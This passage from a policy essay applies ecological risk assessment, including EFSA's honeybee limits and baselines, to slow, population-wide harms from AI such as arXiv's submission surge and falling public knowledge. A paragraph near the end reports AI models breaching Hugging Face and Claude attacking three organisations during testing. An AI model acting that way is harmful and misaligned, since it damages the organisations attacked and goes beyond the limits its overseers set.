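These studies all measure how much people contribute or who contributes. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) instead examines the wording of what people continued to post. It covers 3.8 million answers from January 2019 to March 2024 on 170 sites in the Stack Exchange network. Liu excluded Stack Overflow, which is also part of the network, because it would have dominated the results. The study measures the use of 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "delve", taken from earlier research on scientific papers.

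From the second quarter of 2023, the words on the list were about 14% more common than their earlier trend predicted. To find out whether that was unusual, Liu built 1,000 other lists from ordinary words that had been equally common. These lists serve as reference sites, and their spread gives a normal operating range. 95% of them ended between 9% below and 7% above their trends, and the highest rose about 7%. Selecting the words from the data did not work, because the topics people discussed had also changed and the resulting lists included words like "oxygen" and "egypt".

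On the third of sites whose answers people had edited least before ChatGPT, the words rose about 29% relative to the ordinary lists, while on the most edited third they did not rise at all. This pattern follows how often authors revised their own answers, not how often others did, so it does not fit well with the idea that people avoid posting AI text where others will correct it. Authors who revise their work may have less use for a chatbot. Or generated answers may be more useful, and bother readers less, on the least edited sites, many of which are small technical support forums. Heavily edited sites may also have deleted more AI answers early on, although the evidence Liu could find suggests the opposite.

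Liu had not planned to study editing but identified it by screening 15 characteristics. The result held when Liu split the sites at random and repeated the test, but it needs confirmation elsewhere. The study also has no data on who used AI, and the words do not show whether an answer was right. An assessor could use such a measure to estimate ambient exposure one site at a time, because an average for the whole network would describe neither kind of site.

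### An open case: the flood of preprints

arXiv, the largest server for preprints, is a current case in which the cause is still open. Preprints are papers that researchers make public before a journal has reviewed them. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last figure came with almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. Gault (2026) reports that moderators see more "thin papers of narrow scope", more studies that authors have sliced into several articles, and more dense, AI-written text.

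From 2016 to 2024, submissions grew by about 9.6% a year. At that rate, there would have been about 24,700 in September 2026. The actual total was about 15,700 higher, and this excess made up 39% of all submissions that month. The 39% is not a reliable estimate of AI's share, because ChatGPT had been available for almost two years by September 2024 and the earlier trend therefore already included some AI use. Other factors could also have caused some of the extra growth.

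| Candidate cause | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research and writing | More papers per person, mostly where AI helps most | Submissions per person, by field |
| AI draws people to study AI itself | More people submitting, mostly in computer science | The topics of the new papers |
| Authors cut their work into smaller pieces | More papers, but no more results | Experts' comparison of papers by the same authors |
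| arXiv changes its rules | Sudden steps at known dates | Counts before and after each change, by category |

arXiv's rule changes have probably lowered the count of 40,363, so it may understate how many papers people wanted to submit. In late 2025 arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began requiring an established author to vouch for new authors, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

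The first test in the table is the most useful, and arXiv already holds the data for it. Total submissions equal the number of people submitting multiplied by the average number of papers each submits, and Boboris reports a sharp rise in papers per person. Vocabulary could help show how much of that rise comes from people who use AI, provided researchers compare AI-associated words with ordinary ones, as Liu did. But a scientist who asks a chatbot to correct her English may leave the same traces as one who asks it to write the paper. The moderators' impression that papers are getting thinner deserves weight, but they are tired and see more papers than before. A fairer test would give experts a random sample of papers from 2022 and 2026 with the dates removed, in fields where the topics have changed little, and ask how much each paper adds.

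On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that October still set a record of 42,152 submissions. October has one more day than September, however, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. The cap's effect also depends on how many papers October usually brings. If it usually brings 15% more than September, about 46,400 would have arrived without the cap, and the actual total was 9% lower. If the two months are usually equal, the cap made no visible difference to the total.

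The cap was never likely to change the total number of submissions much, because it affects only papers beyond a person's second in a month, and moderators had already been restraining the most prolific submitters case by case. It also counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so the academic blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. arXiv wants to protect its moderators' time, which a small proportion of authors were using up, so that other people's papers could wait for days or weeks. The length of that wait is a better measure of the cap's success than the number of submissions.

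arXiv's cap on submissions can't be used to measure how much of the growth in submissions is due to AI, because it limits prolific scientists who don't use AI and doesn't affect someone who generates two papers a month. The cap began across all of arXiv on the same day, so no part of arXiv can serve as a control. Other preprint servers could, unless authors respond to the cap by sending their extra papers there. arXiv would have learned more if it had started the cap in a randomly chosen half of its subject categories three months before the rest.

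### Experiments on whole groups

To detect population-level harm from AI, researchers could randomly assign whole towns, schools or firms, rather than individuals, to get a system or wait for it. They would then measure a property of each group, such as the range of views in a town's public meetings. In a staged release, every group eventually gets the system, in random order. Researchers can then compare each group with itself before the release and with the groups still waiting, which show what would have happened anyway.

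Researchers can also use towns to measure how AI affects people who do not use it. They could offer a chatbot to no one in some towns, to a quarter of residents in others and to three quarters in the rest, choosing both the towns and the residents at random. In the invented test of public knowledge, ambient exposure lowered everyone's score by four points, which a comparison of users with non-users missed. Comparing non-users in the three-quarters towns to residents of the towns where no one was offered the chatbot would detect most or all of that drop.

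Such experiments need many groups, because people in one group resemble each other. As with linked failures, the effective sample size is the total size divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is now the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If 40 schools each test 200 pupils and ρ is 0.15, the 8,000 pupils provide an effective sample of about 260. Testing 400 pupils in each school would hardly increase it, while doubling the number of schools would double it. With 40 schools, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. They would need about 120 schools to detect the shift of 0.2 that would noticeably enlarge the group with very poor skills.

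These experiments have serious practical limits. People in a town without the chatbot still read articles that others wrote with it, and residents who want a system can often reach it anyway, as happened in Italy. Experiments are therefore easier with tools that an institution controls, such as a school's tutoring program, than with public chatbots. Companies would also have to cooperate, but many already release new features in stages, and a regulator could ask them to randomize the order and keep the records. A harm that takes ten years to appear will not show up in a staged release that ends after one. Experiments also cannot measure how often rare events occur. For example, no affordable trial would include enough hospitals to estimate the frequency of shared outages.

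Researchers could nearly destroy a population in the Canadian lake to learn about it, but they may not do this to a town. A randomised trial is defensible when experts honestly disagree about whether a system does more good than harm, so that neither group is knowingly made worse off. Consent is difficult because people who refuse to use a chatbot still live among people who use one. Researchers could ask an elected council or school board for permission, let individuals opt out of direct use and measurement, and agree in advance on results that would stop the trial. They could also randomise a protective measure instead of a suspected harm, for example by having a chatbot offer to post solved problems on a public forum in some regions only.

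### When the baseline moves

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, so a long decline looked like a series of small ones. The same thing can happen faster with AI. Someone who starts monitoring Stack Overflow today will treat its current state as normal, even though the site has already lost most of its questions. Even the two-year comparison for arXiv starts from a year when many authors were already using chatbots.

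The stressor also changes. The release of ChatGPT gave researchers one clear date for comparing before and after, but developers have since released new models every few months. A result for one model may not hold for the next. In the vulture case, researchers had to test each drug separately to learn that ketoprofen kills the birds and that meloxicam, which vets use for the same purpose, does not. Assessors can likewise treat each model separately by recording which one people used and when, and by asking developers to keep old versions available so that others can repeat the tests.

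Measuring AI use in each place, instead of relying on release dates, also helps because places adopt AI at different speeds even when a model is released everywhere at once. Measuring early helps too. Many towns, school subjects and professions still use little AI, and surveying them this year would give later assessors a comparison group that AI had barely affected, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had only briefly.

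## Deciding how much harm is too much and who must check

Suppose yearly surveys show that the public knows less about antibiotics than it used to, and an experiment shows that chatbots caused part of the decline. Somebody still has to decide whether the decline matters. In an ecological assessment, assessors judge whether a change is adverse, meaning that it damages something people value, and how severe the damage is. Managers then decide whether to accept the risk, and EPA notes that their other concerns can lead them to accept a very high risk or reject a very low one.

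### Judging how bad a change is

EPA asks assessors to consider the nature and intensity of an effect, its extent in space and time, and the potential for recovery, none of which is decisive alone.

The intensity of an effect differs from its statistical significance. A large study may detect a 1% fall in fish growth that does not affect whether the population survives. A 10% fall in reproduction may do more harm to trees, which reproduce slowly, than to algae, which multiply quickly. A field study that finds no significant effect may have missed a real one, because populations vary naturally, in some sea fish by several orders of magnitude.

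Harm usually increases with the area affected, but damage to a single wetland can matter more than its size suggests if wildlife across the region depends on it. Public knowledge may also depend on small groups. If a few hundred volunteers maintain the medical articles that millions of people rely on, losing half of those volunteers would not show in a national survey for years. Similarly, nutrients can flow into a lake for many years before the water turns cloudy and animals decline.

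Assessors have to define recovery before they can judge it, because ecosystems keep changing and never return to exactly their earlier state. Streams usually recover once sewage stops flowing into them, but an introduced species often stays for good, and extinction is permanent. Neolithic farmers who cleared forests in Britain changed the soil and removed the sources of seed, so trees cannot easily grow there again. Recovery takes weeks or months for plankton, years for invertebrates on a lake bed, and decades for a forest or a fish stock. It depends heavily on whether enough animals remain to breed.

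The harm from a mistaken belief about antibiotics is probably recoverable, like the stream, since a public campaign can correct the belief. Recovery is more doubtful for a question-and-answer site such as Stack Overflow, because beginners become its next experts and most of the beginners' questions have gone. Unwritten knowledge of a craft disappears for good when the last person who has it dies. EPA warns that recovery is hardest to predict for stressors with no natural counterpart, such as synthetic chemicals. That warning applies to AI, which has no close counterpart either.

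### How the EU set a limit for honeybees

EU law allows a pesticide onto the market only if it has no "unacceptable effects" on the environment, but it sets no numerical limit for those effects, as EFSA's *Bees and pesticides* explains. EFSA therefore uses specific protection goals to turn the broad legal aim into something testable. *Guidance to develop specific protection goals options for environmental risk assessment* (2016) describes how assessors first identify a service that nature provides, such as pollination, and the organisms that provide it. They then specify the entity to protect, its attribute, and the size, duration and area of the effect that managers would tolerate. Assessors describe the consequences of each option, and managers choose one.

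According to *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment for bees*, the goal in EFSA's 2013 guidance was that a honeybee colony's strength should fall by no more than 7%, including after the winter. The limit applied to colonies at the edge of a treated field, which are the most exposed, and covered predicted exposures up to the 90th percentile.

EU governments never endorsed that guidance, and in 2019 the European Commission asked EFSA to revise it. The Council of the EU's *Setting a protection goal for honey bees* (2021) records the argument that followed. EFSA had simulated how much the size of healthy colonies varies and found a range of about 23%. Four governments wanted to allow colony size to fall by up to 23%, the full range. Eleven preferred a limit between 10% and 12.8%, four wanted to keep 7%, and four took no position. The Commission proposed 10%, and in June 2021 a majority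 of ministers agreed.

The choice of number depended mostly on what field studies could measure. Under the 2002 guidance, then still in force, they could detect only losses larger than 20% to 25%. Most governments had rejected 7% because they believed no practical study could check it, while EFSA advised that 10% was difficult but possible. If colonies vary equally in both cases, detecting a 7% loss takes about twice as many fields as detecting a 10% loss, so the objection was partly about cost.

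Critics gave other explanations. PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against pesticides, claims in *European Countries “improve” bees’ protection against pesticides* that ministers feared the 7% limit would remove too many products from the market. Berardi (2025) argues that the pesticide industry delayed the 2013 guidance by disputing what counted as valid data, largely in a committee procedure that few outsiders can follow. These explanations are compatible with the Council's, since a company that wants to keep selling a product has good reason to stress that a limit is hard to measure.

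Campaigners also objected to the simulation because industry had paid for 10% of the model's development. PAN Europe's more serious objection is that EFSA counted as healthy a colony that already lived among farm chemicals. Such a colony can be normal for farmland and still be worse off than it would be without pesticides. The highest proposed limit would also have allowed a colony already 23% below average to lose another 23%, leaving it at 59% of the average size.

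### Why draw a line at all

Without an agreed limit, an assessor cannot tell a company beforehand which result would count against its product. The EU has no such limit for bumblebees and solitary bees, because managers had too little data to choose one and asked for more field studies. PAN Europe (2026) reports that in 2022 EFSA could not exclude serious risks to wild bees from the insecticide flupyradifurone. In July 2025 the EU nevertheless extended the insecticide's approval to June 2029, and the Commission later acknowledged that a lack of guidance had prevented a proper assessment of those bees. PAN Europe is a campaign group, but its account suggests that products stay on sale when no limit has been set.

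The argument against bright lines is that they imply more certainty than the science supports. No evidence about bees shows that a 9.9% loss is safe and a 10.1% loss is dangerous, and governments used the same simulations to defend limits from 7% to 23%. *Are Limits of Concern a useful concept* finds a related problem in the EU's rules on genetically modified plants. Applicants must set thresholds for harm, but the laws mostly don't define what condition nature should be in.

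A limit that covers one product at a time can also give false reassurance. According to *EFSA is working to protect bees*, the EU assesses each pesticide on each crop separately. Like the three small cuts to fish reproduction, three pesticides that each shrink a colony by the permitted 10% could together shrink it by 27%, more than the simulated range of natural variation.

Setting a limit on acceptable harm also does not guarantee that regulators will act on it. EFSA published the revised guidance in 2023, and in May 2026 PAN Europe was still asking the Commission to put the rules that would implement it to a vote.

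EFSA assesses invasive species without setting a limit on acceptable harm. Assessors estimate how large the damage will be, where and when it will occur, and how well different responses would work, and managers decide what to tolerate. This suits cases where managers have to make a decision anyway, but it suits AI less well because most AI products stay on the market unless someone acts. For AI, a provisional limit is therefore better than none, provided that it is published with its reasons and a review date, and that nobody describes results within the limit as safe.

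### A draft goal for public knowledge

The accuracy of adults' beliefs about antibiotics makes a good test case because a baseline exists. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, measured it in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the respondents across the EU knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses. The survey usually interviews about 1,000 people in each country. The table shows a draft goal for a country where half of those 1,000 people knew the answer, using EFSA's five dimensions and a sixth, certainty.

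| Dimension | Draft goal | Could anyone defend it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | All adults in the country, whether or not they use AI | Yes, because ambient exposure reaches people who do not use it |
| Attribute | Share who know that antibiotics do not kill viruses | Yes, because the science is settled and the question is already in use |
| Size | A fall of no more than 5 percentage points from 2022 | No, because nobody knows how large a fall would change the way people use antibiotics |
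| Time | No breach in two yearly surveys in a row | Partly: yearly surveys are practical, but tolerating one bad year is a guess |
| Place | The whole country, with no region down by more than 10 points | Only the national part, because nobody could check the regional limit |
| Certainty | An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point national fall | Yes, because 80% is a common convention and the sample size follows from it |

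The sample size comes from the formula for the standard error of the difference between two surveys. If half the people know the answer and the samples are random, with *n*<sub>1</sub> people in the first survey and *n*<sub>2</sub> in the second, then

standard error = √(0.25 ÷ *n*<sub>1</sub> + 0.25 ÷ *n*<sub>2</sub>)

A fall must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected. Another survey of 1,000 people could therefore detect a fall of 6.3 points. Detecting a fall of 5 points would take about 3,600 people. Even a survey of every adult in the country could not reliably detect a fall of less than 4.4 points, because the sampling error in the 2022 survey would remain. A limit of 3 points would be too small to check reliably, which is the fault governments found in the 7% limit for bees.

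The regional limit exists because a fall of 25 points in one region out of ten would lower the national figure by only 2.5 points. But the 2022 survey covered only about 100 people per region, so no later survey could reliably detect a regional fall smaller than 14 points. A new and larger regional baseline would be more precise, but it would describe a public that already uses chatbots. PAN Europe made the same complaint about the healthy colony.

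The two goals also treat causes differently. The bee limit counts only the loss that a pesticide causes, which researchers can estimate by comparing treated and untreated fields. There is no public without AI to compare against, so the draft goal counts any fall, including one that follows a cut in health education. A breach of the draft goal should therefore start an investigation, not a penalty.

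### Triggers and reversible steps

A trigger is a measurement that people agree in advance will lead to a particular action. For the draft goal, the first trigger could be a measured national fall of 3.5 points, the smallest that would be statistically significant with 3,600 people. The survey office would then repeat the survey within six months, while testers put common questions about antibiotics to the most widely used chatbots. If the second survey also found the fall, the health ministry could run a campaign and ask developers to correct any wrong answers. If the fall passed 5 points, and comparisons between places with heavy and light AI use suggested that AI was contributing, a regulator could require chatbots to show the health service's advice first until knowledge recovered. The six-month deadline is a guess.

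Surveys give late warning because people may hear wrong answers for years before the survey average changes. A monthly test of chatbots' answers would give earlier warning and cost little, but it would measure people's exposure to wrong answers, not their beliefs.

The regulator could undo each of these steps, which helps with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. An early mistake does less damage if the measure can be reversed.

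How much to spend on such a measure depends heavily on the chance of recovery. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of doing permanent damage worth 100 units, and a one-year pause would let researchers detect and prevent it. The pause is worth up to 10 units, although nine times out of ten it will prove unnecessary. If people could repair the same damage for 5 units, the pause would be worth only half a unit.

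Remedies can also do lasting harm. EPA gives the example of a marine oil spill, where the clean-up itself affects how well the area recovers. A permanent ban on medical questions to chatbots might send people to worse sources, and it would leave no comparison to show whether the ban helped. Some choices that look reversible are hard to reverse. A hospital can switch off its AI system in an afternoon, but if it has dismissed the staff who did the work before, it may need years to replace them. Keeping some of those staff in practice lets the hospital rebuild its capacity, as a remaining breeding stock lets a fish population recover.

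### What the laws require

Few laws require anyone to look for harms of this kind. The table shows how existing laws apply to the two cases, a slow decline in public knowledge and a shared AI failure in a region's hospitals.

| Law | Who must assess | Decline in public knowledge | Shared hospital failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Partly | No |
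| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Only if the developer identifies it | Only if the developer identifies it |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large developers of the most advanced models | No | Hardly |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring this kind of check. As Hacker and colleagues describe it, the law covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these companies must assess four kinds of systemic risk: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. If a search engine's AI summaries left people knowing less about local politics, that could plausibly count as an effect on civic discourse.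 But each company assesses only its own service, and the law doesn't cover hospital software.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice of 2025, which requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, so it does not cover models that narrow public debate while answering every question honestly. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. Epistemic degradation and correlated failure could qualify, but the developer decides whether they do, and the Act's definition ties systemic risk to the most advanced models.

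California's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. This definition excludes gradual declines and ordinary faults, even a fault that closed ten emergency departments.

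*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, both of which take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). But an audit of one developer's safety practices will not show how many hospitals in a region depend on the same data centre.

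The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, has been able to investigate and fine only since 2 August 2026. Its first test concerns security. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were disputing whether the Act covered these events, since it exempts research.

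*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, the Commission had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. These incidents have dates and known victims, which a regulator would lack in a case built on a slow decline.

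### Who should do the assessing

EU law largely adopts the position that the companies that provide AI should assess its systemic risks. They have the models, the usage records and the specialists, and some scholars consider this the only realistic arrangement because governments have much less expertise. Pesticide regulation is similar. When a first screen cannot exclude a high risk to bees, the company applying for approval must supply further studies. But EFSA specifies which studies and reviews the results, and Berardi describes an industry that fought over the methods even with those safeguards.

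Companies also tend to look for harm where their product is used. No trial of diclofenac on cattle, however honest, would have revealed that it kills vultures. A developer can test its own model thoroughly without learning that a rival's model makes the same mistakes in a nearby hospital. Developers can therefore provide good data on their own models, but they are poorly placed to judge the effect on a population.

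An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research and advocacy centre at Columbia University, argues that organisations that deploy AI should assess particular uses rather than systemic risks, because harm arises from the way technology, people and institutions interact. For example, the United States built a $14.5 billion flood control system after Hurricane Katrina, but depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

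This position fits what deployers can know. A hospital can find out how long its staff could manage without the model, much as a golf course manager can count the dead birds on the greens. But a hospital cannot see what its neighbours have bought, and no householder at Waquoit Bay could have measured, from their own garden, the loss of eelgrass, which required an assessment of the whole bay. The essay's recommendations partly reflect this, since they also include having policymakers map the whole system behind a harm and bring in outside experts. Limiting deployers to assessing their own uses makes sense only if a public body assesses the wider system.

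Others doubt that anyone can predict such harms and would rather invest in resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define as a society's ability to withstand, adjust to and recover from shocks. Corn blight supports this view because no breeder foresaw it. Bristol Bay does too, because its varied salmon populations kept the catch steadier without anyone having to predict which would do badly.

The vultures are evidence against relying on resilience. Their losses spread across a subcontinent, leaving no unharmed population large enough to make up for them, and the decline slowed only after India acted on the cause. Resilience works best against a shock that is brief or hits only part of a system. It can also disappear unnoticed, as it did in California's Central Valley salmon. A government that relied on resilience would still need someone to measure spare capacity and variety every year.

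A national statistics office, which neither sells nor licenses AI, could check whether the antibiotics goal is met. Developers would give the office monthly counts of questions by subject, and testers would have access to the models. People who would object to a government deciding what citizens ought to believe might accept an office that only measures what citizens believe, so an elected body should choose the limit after a public consultation.
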